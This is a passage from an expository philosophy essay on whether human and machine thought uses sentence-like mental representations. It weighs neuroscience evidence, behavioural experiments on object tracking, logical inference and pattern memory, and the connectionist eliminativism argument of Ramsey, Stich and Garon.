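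Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that the 100-step limit excludes only the absurd idea that brains implement symbols the way electronic computers do. They doubted that the firing of neurons was always the relevant event, and noted that symbolic processes can run in parallel. Chater and Oaksford answer that even a limit 10 or 100 times higher would rule out many symbolic algorithms, which typically took millions of machine operations. Classicists therefore can't ignore the speed of neurons, though this argument doesn't refute the classical version.

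Damage gives another reason to look at the hardware. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that any memory can survive local damage if it spreads its contents over physical space. Chater and Oaksford reply that this is not enough. If the patterns for symbols are arbitrary, a damaged pattern may resemble an unrelated symbol or none at all. But if things with similar meanings have similar patterns, a damaged system that can't find "peach" will tend to produce something like "apricot". Some people with brain damage make errors of this kind. A classicist could explain this by giving related symbols similar patterns, but then the symbols' internal make-up would affect what people think and say.

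### What Piccinini finds in the brain

Piccinini holds that the classical version needs digital representations, and he looks for them in several places.

Spikes seem promising as digits, because a neuron either fires one or doesn't. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts used this fact to model neurons as logic gates. But a digital computer divides time into definite intervals, each of which holds one digit. The brain has no such intervals, so nothing determines where one digit would end and the next begin. Spikes affect other neurons through their rate and timing, which both vary continuously. In the 1990s some researchers searched for precise, recurring groups of three or four spikes that might have served as a code, but these groups turned out to be statistical artefacts.

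A digital code also needs clearly separate positions. The 3 in "35" means thirty because of its position. Position matters in the brain too, since neighbouring patches of the visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the scene. But these patches blend into each other and their activity is graded, so they don't form a string of digits.

Neurons also do not seem to perform digital operations. A typical neuron combines inputs from thousands of connections over continuous time, and many chemical influences affect when it fires. Piccinini adds that any feature the brain represents can affect what it does next. In a classical system, by contrast, an operation on the symbol for John depends only on which symbol it is.

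He also argues that the brain isn't modular enough to implement a classical architecture. Such architectures usually keep processors separate from memory and divide the work among specialized units. In the brain, one region often takes part in many functions, several regions can perform the same function, and what a region does varies with the task. The same connections also process information, store it and change as the animal learns.

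Graded signals are the weakest part of this case, because the voltages in a computer are graded too. In one widely used family of chips, an input below 0.8 volts counts as 0 and an input above 2 volts counts as 1, and differences within each range don't affect the result. Piccinini accepts that graded states can form a digital code. But he says this takes very precise wiring, a clock and elaborate control systems, and that there is no evidence of these in the brain. The brain's wiring is partly ordered and partly random.

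The argument therefore depends largely on neuroscientists' failure to find a classical architecture in the brain, which is evidence against one only if they would probably have found it had it existed. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simple microprocessor, the MOS 6502, whose design is fully known. The methods did not recover its organization. Piccinini answers that another team had already used finer-grained methods to work out how the same chip operates. But nobody has such a detailed record of a working human brain, so the failure to find a classical architecture there is weaker evidence than he suggests. His better answer is that nobody should believe in a hidden architecture without some positive evidence for it.

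The evidence about modularity counts against only some classical theories. Piccinini distinguishes a weak version, which requires only digital representation and processing, from stronger ones that add a separate memory or stored programs. Fodor and Pylyshyn don't insist on a separate controlling unit, and they allow a machine's whole program to be part of its wiring. They do require structured symbols and operations that respond to that structure. Piccinini thinks the weak version explains too little to be worth defending. He may be right, but a brain without a separate memory could still fit the weak version.

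### A symbolic machine made of neurons

Two anonymous readers of Piccinini's paper raise almost the same objection. They accept that neurons are graded and noisy, but suggest that large populations of them could behave, at a higher level, like a machine that processes discrete symbols. One reader calls this a virtual machine, and the other points out that in computers, one architecture often implements another.

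Piccinini replies that a virtual machine consists of data and instructions in a digital computer's memory, together with the running of those instructions. It requires digital codes, memory addresses and a memory separate from the processor. He denies that the brain has any of these, so he thinks the objection assumes what is in dispute.

Piccinini reads "virtual machine" too narrowly. His reading is the usual one in computing, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's examples encourage it, but the claim that neurons implement mental sentences requires only a system whose higher-level states are discrete and follow one another according to rules. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* distinguishes whether a network implements a language of thought at all from whether it implements a particular design we already had in mind. Piccinini's reply is about one such design, the program-controlled computer.

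Discrete states can arise without a program. Suppose a group of neurons has an overall activity, x, between 0 and 1, and the connections within the group change x to 3x² − 2x³ at each step. An activity of 0.8 becomes 0.90, then 0.97, then almost 1. An activity of 0.3 becomes 0.22, then 0.12, then 0.04. Any activity above 0.5 moves towards 1 and any below 0.5 moves towards 0, so the group corrects small disturbances. Several such groups could hold a symbol, and connections among them could make one stable pattern lead to another. The system would need no stored instructions or memory addresses.

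Piccinini accepts that networks can settle into stable states and that brains sort continuous variation into categories, but he denies that the brain treats these categories as the basic symbols of a digital code. The example doesn't show that it does. To have mental sentences, a brain would also have to combine stable states into larger structures and operate on those structures according to their form.

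The assembly calculus, a more developed proposal, is a mathematical model that Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues published in 2020. It describes assemblies, which are groups of neurons that tend to fire together. In the model, an assembly in one area can create a copy of itself in another, and two assemblies can merge into a third that is linked to both. Networks that use such operations could in principle carry out any computation. Piccinini treats the model as a demonstration of what idealized neurons could do. He says many mechanisms in models of this general kind have no support from current physiology.

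His broader answer is that digital codes need careful organization, and nobody has found it in the brain. This answer doesn't depend on how we read "virtual machine". He concludes that the evidence rules out the classical version, but it only leaves that version without direct support from neuroscience. Step 3, read in the strong sense of "sentence-like", is therefore more likely than not to be true, but the evidence does not establish it.

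### Networks that only partly follow rules

Chalmers has a different objection to the implementation reply, based on artificial networks. In his strict sense of "implement", a network must match the symbolic algorithm's results every time. A network trained on the past tense of English verbs might add "-ed" to most new verbs, as a simple rule would, but turn the made-up verb "spling" into "splung" because it resembles "fling" and "sting". The network would not implement the rule, even though the rule describes much of its behaviour.

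Chalmers thinks the most successful networks are all like this. They may be able to combine representations, take them apart and draw something like logical inferences. But he says these operations are a tiny fraction of what a network can do with distributed patterns, since it can also operate on a whole pattern at once. He argues that the other operations probably account for much of the networks' ability, and that symbolic programs can't match it.

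Chalmers may overstate this when he says that such networks never implement symbolic algorithms. A counterexample would be a program that uses meaningful symbols and gives the same results as the network. The computer that runs a language model doesn't qualify, because its symbols don't stand for the things the model represents. But it is hard to rule out a counterexample for every network, especially one that has learned a narrow task with a simple rule. Chalmers's evidence also concerns machines. It shows that a system can handle language very well without a classical architecture, but not that the brain is such a system.

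Chalmers's distinction between implementing symbols and having sentence-like structure matters more for the parity argument. He says language models arguably have structured representations of facts, such as that Biden is president, without classical symbols. If brains are similar, the implementation reply fails, but step 3 is still false in the weak sense.

### Cells that respond to walls and objects

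Some researchers think that neuroscientists have already found parts of a symbol system. Kazanina and Poeppel (2023), in *The neural ingredients for a language of thought are available*, look for it in the rat's navigation system, which includes the hippocampus and neighbouring regions. One of their main examples is the border cell, a neuron that fires when the rat is right next to a barrier.

Border cells respond to very different obstacles. One cell fired along the west wall of a box, and still fired along the same edge after researchers removed the walls, leaving a 60-centimetre drop. Another fired at a newly added wall when it blocked the rat's path, but not when the researchers lifted it out of the way. Border cells also fire immediately at boundaries new to the animal.

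Kazanina and Poeppel compare such a cell to a predicate in logic, the part of a statement that describes an item. "Boundary(X)" is true if there is a boundary at place X, whatever it is made of. Object cells similarly respond to objects of any shape, even in the dark. Other neurons seem to combine predicates. One kind fires only when the rat is in a particular place and facing a particular way. In a new environment, such a cell keeps its preferred direction but fires in a different place, which Kazanina and Poeppel take as evidence that the brain can form new combinations as needed.

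A smoke alarm also responds to many kinds of smoke, including smoke from things that have never burned before. We could describe its signal as "Smoke(kitchen)", but the alarm has no separate part that means "kitchen". So an abstract response is not enough for a sentence-like representation. Kazanina and Poeppel do think that other cells represent which object is present, and they compare the concept cells found in people to names. But they leave open how the brain represents negation, words like "all", and predicates with more than one place, such as "called", which needs both a caller and a person called. So the spatial cells do not yet show how neurons could express that John called Mary.

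Van Bree (2024) argues this point in *Why the neural ingredients for a language of thought are not like spatial cells*. A rat's map is the same whether we list the border to the west or the object to the south first, but the meaning of "John loves Mary" depends on how its parts fit together. He also objects that Kazanina and Poeppel don't explain how the brain represents the places themselves or inserts them into predicates.

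Van Bree's other main objection concerns remapping, the change in a cell's responses when an animal enters a different environment. Some remapping is compatible with the reply, since a border cell whose field curves to follow a round wall still represents a border. But some spatial cells stop responding to locations altogether in a new environment. He argues that an inner word must be available in every context, so a cell that stops representing its predicate in some environments can't be one.

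This is a good objection to treating single cells as words, but not to the idea that the brain has words. A computer can store the symbol for John in one place today and another tomorrow, as long as the program can find it. A brain might likewise use different neurons for the same symbol at different times. Van Bree replies to this defence that the brain would then need another mechanism to assign roles to neurons and connect them with the right contents. He suspects that the real ingredients of a language of thought lie in that mechanism. It would resemble the control systems that Piccinini says neuroscientists have not found.

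Piccinini also worries that if ordinary spatial cells count as predicates, the brain does have a language of thought, but one that is thoroughly nonclassical and far from the analogy with computer languages that inspired Fodor. Accepting Kazanina and Poeppel's conclusion would then do little to rescue the classical version.

### Whether memory needs symbols

In their 2009 book, *Memory and the Computational Brain*, Randy Gallistel and Adam King approach the question by asking what memory has to do. They start from behaviour such as dead reckoning, in which an animal keeps track of its position by adding up its own movements. Suppose an ant leaves its nest and walks 3 metres east, 6 metres north, 1 metre east and 3 metres south. It is now 4 metres east and 3 metres north of the nest, so the straight route home is 5 metres long. To take that route, the ant must have carried forward some record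 of its earlier movements and combined it with the later ones. *The physical basis of memory* describes carrying information forward as the basic function of memory.

The Brains Blog's *challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010) sets out the book's argument. Many abilities of this kind require a read/write memory, where the brain can store values and later retrieve them for computation. Gallistel and King think the usual theory, that memories are stored in synapses (the connections between neurons), does not allow for such a memory. They conclude that it probably consists of molecules such as RNA, and that neuroscientists should adopt a digital theory of cognition.

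Gallistel treats the neural facts as relevant. In *The neurobiological bases for the computational theory of mind* (2018), he grants that if memory consists of lasting changes in synapses, the brain contains no physical symbols. He therefore doubts that memory consists of such changes. This defence of mental sentences is riskier than Fodor and Pylyshyn's because it commits him to a specific claim about the brain that experiments could refute.

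The philosopher Alex Morgan has criticized the argument for misunderstanding how the theory of computation applies to nervous systems. Piccinini recommends Morgan's critique and adds that a universal computer needs unlimited memory, but a brain is finite, and a finite system can have the same abilities without a separate read/write store. Even if synapses alone can't explain some ability, a classical architecture is only one of many possible explanations.

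Dead reckoning illustrates this. In a 2017 model by Thomas Stone and colleagues, based on the anatomy of the bee's brain, different groups of neurons keep running totals of the distance travelled in different directions, and their combined activity can guide the bee home. Nothing in the model writes a number to an address and fetches it later. However, a running total is an easy case, because the brain always updates it in the same way. Gallistel and King also discuss birds that remember many hiding places for food and what they put in each. This kind of memory is closer to what a person needs to store thousands of separate facts and combine any of them later.

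Some evidence suggests that memory may not depend on synapses alone. In 2018 researchers took RNA from sea slugs that had learned to react more strongly to a threat and injected it into untrained slugs, which then became more sensitive too. RNA also has a digital structure, being a string of four kinds of unit, and in 2022 Hessameddin Akhlaghpour showed how it could in principle support universal computation. Piccinini accepts that molecules inside neurons may store some information. He suggests that they might record which connections a neuron should form or restore, in which case thinking itself would still happen through ordinary neural activity.

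A molecular symbol store would also have to exchange information with the rest of the brain. Three questions from another post on The Brains Blog remain unanswered: how spikes would become RNA strings with the right content, how the brain would find the right string when it needed it, and how the string would turn back into spikes that move muscles. If Gallistel is right, though, step 2 might be true of Ann's thought that John called Mary while she is having it, but false of the belief she keeps while she sleeps.

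## Behavioural evidence that human thought is sentence-like

Defenders of the language of thought can look for evidence of mental sentences in behaviour without waiting for neuroscientists to find them in the brain, because the format of a memory affects the mistakes people make with it. If Ann writes down a phone number from memory and swaps two digits, she probably stored the digits as separate items. If she had stored a picture of the number, she would be more likely to confuse digits that look alike, such as 3 and 8.

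Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) apply this kind of reasoning to hundreds of experimental results in *The best game in town*. They conclude that many parts of the human mind use sentence-like representations. If they are right, people can meet the sentence standard, whatever their neurons look like. They concentrate on vision, infants, animals and fast automatic judgments, where words seem to play little part. So their case also challenges Piccinini, who thinks that people have a language of thought but that it covers little more than inner speech.

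### Six marks of a language of thought

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues look for six marks of a language-like format:

| Mark | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | A representation has separable parts with their own meanings | Deleting "pink" from "a pink square" leaves the square |
| Role-filler independence | An item stays the same whatever role it fills, and so does the role | The same John calls Mary and gets a call from her |
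| Predicate-argument structure | A predicate applies to an item to make something true or false | "Is tall" applied to Mary |
| Logical operators | There are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if" | "A or B" and "not A" together give B |
| Inferential promiscuity | Representations feed automatically into reasoning, without the help of spoken language | Ann remembers that the coffee has run out and decides to stop at the shop |
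| Abstract content | A symbol can stand for a category without any sensory detail | "Bottle", with no particular shape or colour |

Predicate-argument structure has to be in the vehicle itself, so a signal such as the lamp in Ann's window would not have it.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues predict that the marks on this list cluster, so that a system with one is more likely to have the others. They say that many of the marks, perhaps all, are individually unnecessary, so the list is not a definition, and that other formats may share some of them. Feathers, beaks and flight cluster similarly in birds, although penguins cannot fly. Porot and Mandelbaum add that each mark leads to its own predictions, so researchers can test for them separately. Mandelbaum, Dunham and colleagues (2022), in *Problems and Mysteries of the Many Languages of Thought*, suggest that one mind may have several languages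 of thought with different marks. Vision, for example, may not use logical operators.

The philosopher Alex Madva, in a commentary published with the 2023 article, objects that some of this clustering is trivial. The article usually treats predicate-argument structure as requiring discrete constituents and role-filler independence, so those three are bound to occur together. This is a fair point, but abstract content and inferential promiscuity could easily have occurred alone. In their response to the commentaries, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues admit that they don't know whether the marks make a format language-like or are only symptoms of something deeper. They provisionally assume that the marks are symptoms.

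### Keeping track of objects

When several things move at once, the visual system seems to keep a temporary record of each, which psychologists call an object file. In 1988 Fodor's co-author Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm showed people ten identical items moving at random and asked them to track some of them. People could track as many as five. They can also keep tracking an item while its colour changes, or after forgetting its colour. The part of the file that stands for the item itself therefore seems to be separate from the parts that stand for its properties.

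In 2011 Daryl Fougnie and George Alvarez tested whether the properties are also separate from each other. People looked at several coloured shapes, held them in memory for a moment, and then reported the colour and orientation of one of them. Suppose someone forgets the colour and the orientation on 40% of trials each. If the memory were a single unit, the two features would always disappear together, on 40% of trials. If the features were independent, both would disappear on 16% of trials (0.4 × 0.4) and exactly one on 48%.

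People's actual errors were largely independent. Even when they had completely forgotten one feature, they often reported the other correctly. This remained true when they had to repeat words aloud during the task, which makes it hard to rehearse a description such as "red, tilted left". In other experiments, people attributed one object's property to another, for example by misremembering which of two objects was open. This suggests that a property is represented in the same way whichever object it belongs to, as role-filler independence requires.

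Object files also seem to have abstract content. In an experiment Robert Gordon and David Irwin published in 2000, pictures appeared briefly in two objects on a screen, and the objects then moved. People responded faster to the word "apple" if it appeared in the object that had contained the apple picture. The file must have stored something that a picture and a word have in common. The link had to be more than a loose association, because earlier work had found no such benefit for related words such as "bread" and "butter".

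Independent forgetting alone does not show that thought has sentence structure. People might lose colours and orientations independently because the brain keeps them in separate maps. Fougnie and Alvarez favoured this kind of explanation because they found that errors were less independent for features that the visual system encodes together.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues therefore also look for a difference between subject and predicate. When an object passes behind a screen, the visual system treats what emerges as a different object if it appears in the wrong place, but usually as the same object if only its colour has changed. Location thus helps to fix which object the file is about, while colour is often just a property the file records. The English sentences "that round thing is red" and "that red thing is round" differ similarly in which property picks out the object and which is attributed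 to it.

A spreadsheet can also use one column to find a row and keep other facts in the rest. Whether such a row is a simple sentence is partly a matter of definition. But Quilty-Dunn and colleagues know of no research on whether object files contain logical operators. So even if each file is a simple sentence, there is no evidence yet that these sentences combine into complex ones, which is part of Piccinini's minimum for a language-like system.

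### Finding a sticker by elimination

Tests for logical operators often use the inference "A or B, not A, therefore B". In the usual version, a researcher hides a reward in one of two cups and shows that one of them is empty. Many animals and two-year-old children then choose the other cup. But they could succeed without the logical operators "or" and "not". They might start with two separate thoughts, "maybe in this cup" and "maybe in that cup", and drop the one about the empty cup.

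In 2016 Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey published a four-cup version of the task, in which simply avoiding the empty cup is less useful. The researcher hides one sticker in cup A or B and another in cup C or D, then shows the child that A is empty and lets the child choose one cup. B must now contain a sticker, while C and D each have a 50% chance. A child who reasons "A or B, not A, so B" will always pick B, whereas a child who has only ruled out A will see the other three cups as equally possible and pick B a third of the time.

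Carey (2023), *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?*, reports that results from many replications fit neither pattern. Children aged two and a half choose B half the time. At three, 80% still do, and the rest always choose B. Chimpanzees also choose the certain cup half the time.

Carey suggests that these children choose the certain cup only half the time because they imagine one definite location for each sticker and forget that they were guessing. They might imagine one sticker in B and the other in C, and then have no reason to prefer either cup. A three-cup version of the task supports this explanation. One sticker goes into a single cup and the other into one of a pair, so children don't have to rule anything out, yet they still choose the certain cup only half the time. Their difficulty seems to be with the idea that something is merely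 possible.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that the cup tasks may overload children's memory. In a 2023 study, Stephanie Alderete and Fei Xu showed children two transparent gumball machines. One might produce the gumball the child wanted, and the other was certain to. Three-year-olds chose the right machine about 90% of the time. This is good evidence that the cup tasks underestimate what children know about possibility. It is weaker evidence of logic without language, because three-year-olds can talk and can see what is in the machines.

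The reply also cites an African grey parrot called Griffin, who chose the certain cup on nearly every trial and did better than five-year-old children. This result is hard to explain by imagined locations, but it comes from one bird, who had learned to use some English words.

Younger infants can't reliably choose between cups, so researchers measure how long they look at things. In a 2018 experiment by Nicolò Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues, 12-month-old infants saw a snake and a ball go behind a screen. A cup scooped up one of them, but the infants couldn't tell which. The snake then came out from behind the screen, so the cup had to contain the ball. When the cup turned out to contain a snake, the infants looked longer, as infants generally do when something surprises them. While they could work out the answer, their pupils widened and their eyes moved as adults' did in the same task.

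Carey thinks object files can explain this without logic. The infant has one file for the snake and one for the ball. When the snake appears, the infant updates the snake's file and matches the remaining file to the remaining object. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues answer that adults, who can certainly reason by elimination, show the same eye movements. But adults might use object files for such an easy problem too. Cesana-Arlotti has also found that infants' pupils widen more when a hidden object could be either of two things than when it could be only one. This suggests that they consider both possibilities, though it doesn't show that they have a symbol for "or". Porot and Mandelbaum point out that a thinker can do something like negation with images alone, by picturing a park with no rabbit in it.

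Fifteen-month-olds who watch a researcher reveal that one of two cups is empty still choose the empty cup half the time. Children begin to succeed at this task at about 17 months, when they already understand "no" and "not". Carey concludes that animals and infants who have no language probably do not make logical inferences. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues ask why, if learning "not" makes the difference, three-year-olds still do so badly with more cups.

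If Carey is right, a sentence standard that required logical operators would have the awkward implication that a one-year-old who reaches into a box for her toy does not believe that the toy is in the box. A proponent of the parity argument could then argue from infants instead of neurons.

### Logic in quick reactions

Psychologists distinguish the attitudes people report from implicit attitudes, which show up in fast reactions. The usual measure is the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort names and words as quickly as they can by pressing keys. If someone is faster when a group's names share a key with unpleasant words, researchers infer a negative attitude toward that group. Many psychologists used to think implicit attitudes were just associations, built up by encountering two things together.

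In experiments published in 2021, Benedek Kurdi and Yarrow Dunham tested whether implicit attitudes follow associations or logic. Participants read about Ibbonif, a member of an invented group called the Niffites. They read, for example, that they should conclude he was trustworthy if they saw a green circle, but malicious if they saw a purple pentagon. They then saw one of the shapes, and the researchers measured both explicit and implicit attitudes. Participants' implicit attitudes depended on which shape they had seen. A process that only counted associations should have left them neutral, since Ibbonif's name appeared with one good word and one bad one. Participants who read a conditional sentence but saw no shape formed no implicit attitude in either direction.

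One of the studies used premises from which people often draw an invalid conclusion, such as inferring that it has rained because rain makes the street wet and the street is wet. Participants who accepted such an inference in a control question also changed their implicit attitudes to match it, while those who rejected it did not. Participants' fast reactions therefore followed their own reasoning, including its mistakes. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also describe work in which a single statement about a group affected implicit attitudes more than 37 actual pairings of the group with pleasant or unpleasant things.

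These experiments are strong evidence against pure association, but they don't show the format in which the attitude is stored. The participants read the information in English, so they could have done the logical work while reading and then stored only a simple link between Ibbonif and something bad. A different task provides evidence that logic also operates automatically. People who only have to say whether "Penguins fly" is true are slower to reject it when it follows from the premises "All birds fly" and "Penguins are birds". The argument's form interferes with their answer even though they have no reason to consider it, and even when they have to remember something else at the same time.

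Madva replies that hardly anyone who follows this research still defends pure association, and that the article lists successes while leaving out results that fit less well. In a 2023 analysis of many experiments, Kurdi, Dunham and a co-author concluded that no current theory is well placed to predict all the findings. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues take Madva's first point as a sign of how thoroughly their side has won. They accept that associations exist and claim only that associations can't explain everything.

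### Patterns on an octagon

People's memory for regular patterns provides another line of evidence. *Symbols and mental programs* (Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments in which a dot moves to each of the eight corners of an octagon in some order. People can usually remember only five or six unrelated locations, and they made errors more than half the time when the order was irregular. They did much better with equally long sequences that contained zigzags, squares or other regular shapes.

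The researchers explain this with a small language of geometry, whose instructions include rotation, reflection and repetition. If we number the corners from 1 to 8 clockwise, one zigzag is 1, 8, 2, 7, 3, 6, 4, 5. A person could store this as one instruction instead of eight numbers: go to the mirror-image corner, and do this four times, starting one corner further along each time. Instructions can also contain other instructions. A square is a quarter turn repeated four times, and two squares are that whole instruction carried out twice.

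People remembered a sequence better when its shortest possible description in this language was shorter. They often anticipated the rest of a sequence after seeing only three to five locations. Preschool children and Mundurucu speakers in the Amazon with little or no schooling did this too, so the ability does not depend on geometry lessons. The brain areas whose activity varied with description length differed from the classical language areas, which is evidence against people describing the patterns to themselves in words.

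People's errors and response times closely follow the length of a pattern's description. This is some of the best behavioural evidence for discrete mental symbols, because the symbolic account predicts how difficult each pattern will be, not just that people can learn it. But another kind of system might find the same patterns easy if it were sensitive to symmetry and repetition. In another commentary, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues note that neural networks can capture the same learning tendencies as symbolic models. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that a successful model need not share its format with the mind, but they think the close fit with description length is telling.

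The language of geometry is also unlike a language for beliefs. "Turn a quarter, four times" is an instruction, with no subject or predicate, and it is neither true nor false. The experiments suggest that people can build nested structures from a small set of symbols, but they do not show that a belief, such as Ann's belief that John called Mary, is one of those structures.

### Whether the marks add up to a sentence

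Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, argues that people would behave differently if the proposed marks of a language of thought described their thinking. In a nonverbal task he ran with Lilia Rissman, participants had to work out a category that depended on who was the agent and who was the patient. About 40% failed in the time available. Those who succeeded applied the category more readily to new cases that resembled their training examples, and to more typical agents. If "agent" were a slot that stayed the same whoever filled it, some agents should not count as better agents than others.

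The 40% is less damaging than it looks, because someone can easily see who is chasing whom and still fail to guess that the experimenter has this in mind. The effect of typicality is more of a problem, because overlapping patterns would be expected to produce graded roles. But people also call 7 a better example of an odd number than 447, even though they know that both are odd. Judgments of typicality may therefore reveal more about how people apply a concept than about how they represent it.

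Lupyan also asks why people find rules so hard if logical symbols underlie their thinking. Children under about five struggle to learn categories based on even the simplest logical rules, and adults have notorious difficulty learning a category defined by "A or B but not both". Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that many errors come from how the mind forms and updates beliefs, not from their format. This may be true, but it makes their hypothesis harder to test, because if good reasoning is evidence for mental sentences, bad reasoning should sometimes be evidence against them. The reply is most convincing where it leads to a new experiment, as the appeal to memory load did with the gumball machines.

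Apart from his argument from neuroscience, Piccinini makes the more basic objection that a format could have all six marks and still not be sentence-like. This is hard to accept if the marks are defined strictly, because a vehicle with a real predicate, argument and logical operators would seem to meet his own minimum requirements. But experiments detect the marks only through their effects, which can have other causes. Smolensky's grids, for example, give back the same John in either role without containing him as a separate part. If having a mark only means passing a test for it, Piccinini is right that a system could have all six without having inner sentences.

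Chalmers accepts that people have structured representations, but objects that this establishes only the representational version of the hypothesis. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues respond that combining representations and drawing inferences from them are computations, so their evidence also supports computation over mental sentences. They leave open whether some finer-grained process carries out those computations. Their reply therefore defends more than the representational version, but it is compatible with the nonclassical version and gives no particular support to the classical one.

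### What behaviour shows about vehicles, in people and machines

In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson argued that behaviour alone can't settle what format a mind uses, because different formats can produce the same behaviour if the processes that use them also differ. For example, a memory that mixed colour and orientation could still produce independent forgetting of the two, if the process that read it sometimes recovered one feature and missed the other. Behaviour can still make some combinations of format and process much more plausible than others.

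Independent forgetting in vision is still useful for step 3. In the grids for "John called Mary", losing one unit damages only the representation of John if each role has its own register, but damages the representations of both people if the roles are mixed. Independent forgetting looks more like the result of separate registers. Psychologists could run a similar test closer to belief by having people learn many facts about who called whom. If people forgot the caller and the person called independently, that would be some evidence that the brain stores the two roles separately. Recordings have not settled whether it does.

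Researchers could give many of these tests to a machine. A language model can read about Ibbonif or continue a sequence of corners, and using new names and patterns would reduce the chance that the answers were in its training data. Correct answers would not be enough, because the human evidence depends heavily on errors and delays. In a 2020 study that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues cite, image-recognition networks trained to distinguish circles from squares classified a circle as a square if its outline consisted of small jagged edges, which showed that they were relying on local detail rather than overall shape. A language model that still has the whole text in its input does not need to remember it, so researchers would have to find conditions in which it makes mistakes and compare those mistakes with people's.

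Mandelbaum and colleagues leave open whether neural networks owe some of their success to language-like structures inside them. If a network made the same pattern of errors as people, anyone who infers sentence-like thought from human behaviour would need a reason not to infer it in the network too. One possible reason is that language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and might reproduce the effects of sentence-like thought without having it. Researchers could test this more directly in networks than in people. Given a sentence about one person calling another, they could change the activity of chosen units and see whether the network's output changes the caller but keeps the person called the same.

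## Whether distributed storage leaves room for separate beliefs

Step 5 of the parity argument is that humans have beliefs. Few people doubt it, but Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, described a possible discovery that they thought would refute it. They assume only that beliefs are separate from each other, not that they have the structure of sentences. Some neural networks store information in a way that seems to leave nothing separate enough to be a belief.

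### Losing one belief and acting on another

Everyday psychology is the shared set of ideas people use to explain each other's behaviour. Ramsey and colleagues argue that it treats beliefs as meaningful states that cause actions and other beliefs. It also treats them as functionally discrete, meaning one belief can come, go or have effects without the others.

For example, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Egan points out that, strictly, no belief can be forgotten in isolation. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something. But she grants that everyday psychology is committed to the view that beliefs can be forgotten nearly in isolation.

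Separateness also matters when someone has two reasons for the same action. Alice wants to send some e-mails and believes she can send them from her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes he will be there. If she goes to the office, then according to everyday psychology she may have gone only for the second reason, even if she would have gone to send the e-mails had she not wanted to talk to him.

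Neither example depends on sentence structure. Ramsey and colleagues mention psychological models that store beliefs as sentences, and others that store each proposition as a node with labelled links to concepts such as "cat" and "paws". Deleting a node removes its proposition and leaves the others unchanged.

### Sixteen propositions in one set of weights

To show how a network could lack separate beliefs, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to classify 16 propositions about dogs, cats and fish as true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They encoded each proposition as a string of ones and zeros, with eight digits for the animal and eight for the feature. "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111, and "Dogs have paws" was 11000011 00110011. They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for each of the ten true propositions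 and below 0.1 for each of the six false ones. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, as is usual, Network A has 68 weights. It also has five biases, which set how easily units become active. Everything it has learned about animals is in these 73 numbers, and none of them is reserved for a single proposition. The codes for all three animals begin with 11, so the weights from the first two input units affect every answer. "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" each turn on eight input units, six of which are the same. Adjusting a weight to correct one answer will therefore usually change others.

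Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way, but with a seventeenth proposition, "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the extra proposition. The researchers concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one proposition played a part in a given answer.

The comparison between the networks is weaker evidence than it looks, because two networks trained on the same 16 propositions can also end up with very different weights if they start from different random values. There is also a simpler way to add the new proposition. The code for "eggs" turns on two input units that are off in all 16 of the others, so we could change only the eight weights from those two units in Network A. The 16 old answers would stay exactly the same, and suitable weights would change the hidden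 units' activity enough to make the network classify "Fish have eggs" as true. It would probably then classify "Dogs have eggs" as true too, so the change would be cruder than Henry's forgetting. This method also wouldn't work for the original 16, whose codes overlap much more. But it shows that a network can gain information without disturbing what it already has, even if training doesn't work that way.

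The argument applies only to networks that meet three conditions. The network must spread each proposition widely over its weights. Its hidden units must be subsymbolic. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) uses this term for networks whose numbers correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. Finally, the network must be a model of thought itself, because if it only implements a system of mental sentences, those sentences could be the separate beliefs.

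### The parity argument in reverse

Someone who is more confident that beliefs must be separate than that step 5 is true can run the parity argument in reverse, while still treating humans and machines equally. They can argue that if human brains store information as Network A does, then humans have no beliefs, and neither do machines that store information in the same way.

Ramsey and colleagues defend only the conditional claim that if such networks turn out to be accurate models of human memory, there are no beliefs. They expected critics of connectionism, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, to welcome that claim as a reason to reject the networks.

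Patricia and Paul Churchland are the best-known defenders of eliminativism, the view that there are no beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, Patricia Churchland argued in 1986 that it is hard to see where in the brain we could find anything like the sentence structure that beliefs seem to have. Her argument is close to steps 1 to 4 of the parity argument, but she draws the opposite conclusion. Paul Churchland, in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, grants that everyday psychology is remarkably successful at explaining and predicting what people do. But he regards it as a theory, and one that has stagnated. It does not explain why we dream or how we learn, and early folk theories of physics and disease turned out to be badly wrong.

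A theory can be incomplete without being false, so everyday psychology's failure to explain dreams is not strong evidence against it. Critics also object that eliminativists refute themselves, because asserting something requires believing it. Eliminativists answer that this link between assertion and belief is part of the everyday psychology they reject. That seems fair, but they still need another account of assertion.

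Beliefs could still exist even if everyday psychology is wrong about their being separate. Astronomers before Copernicus were wrong about how planets move, but the planets they studied were real. In contrast, chemists concluded that there was no phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off. Ramsey and colleagues admit that deciding which of these cases a mistaken theory resembles is a judgment call.

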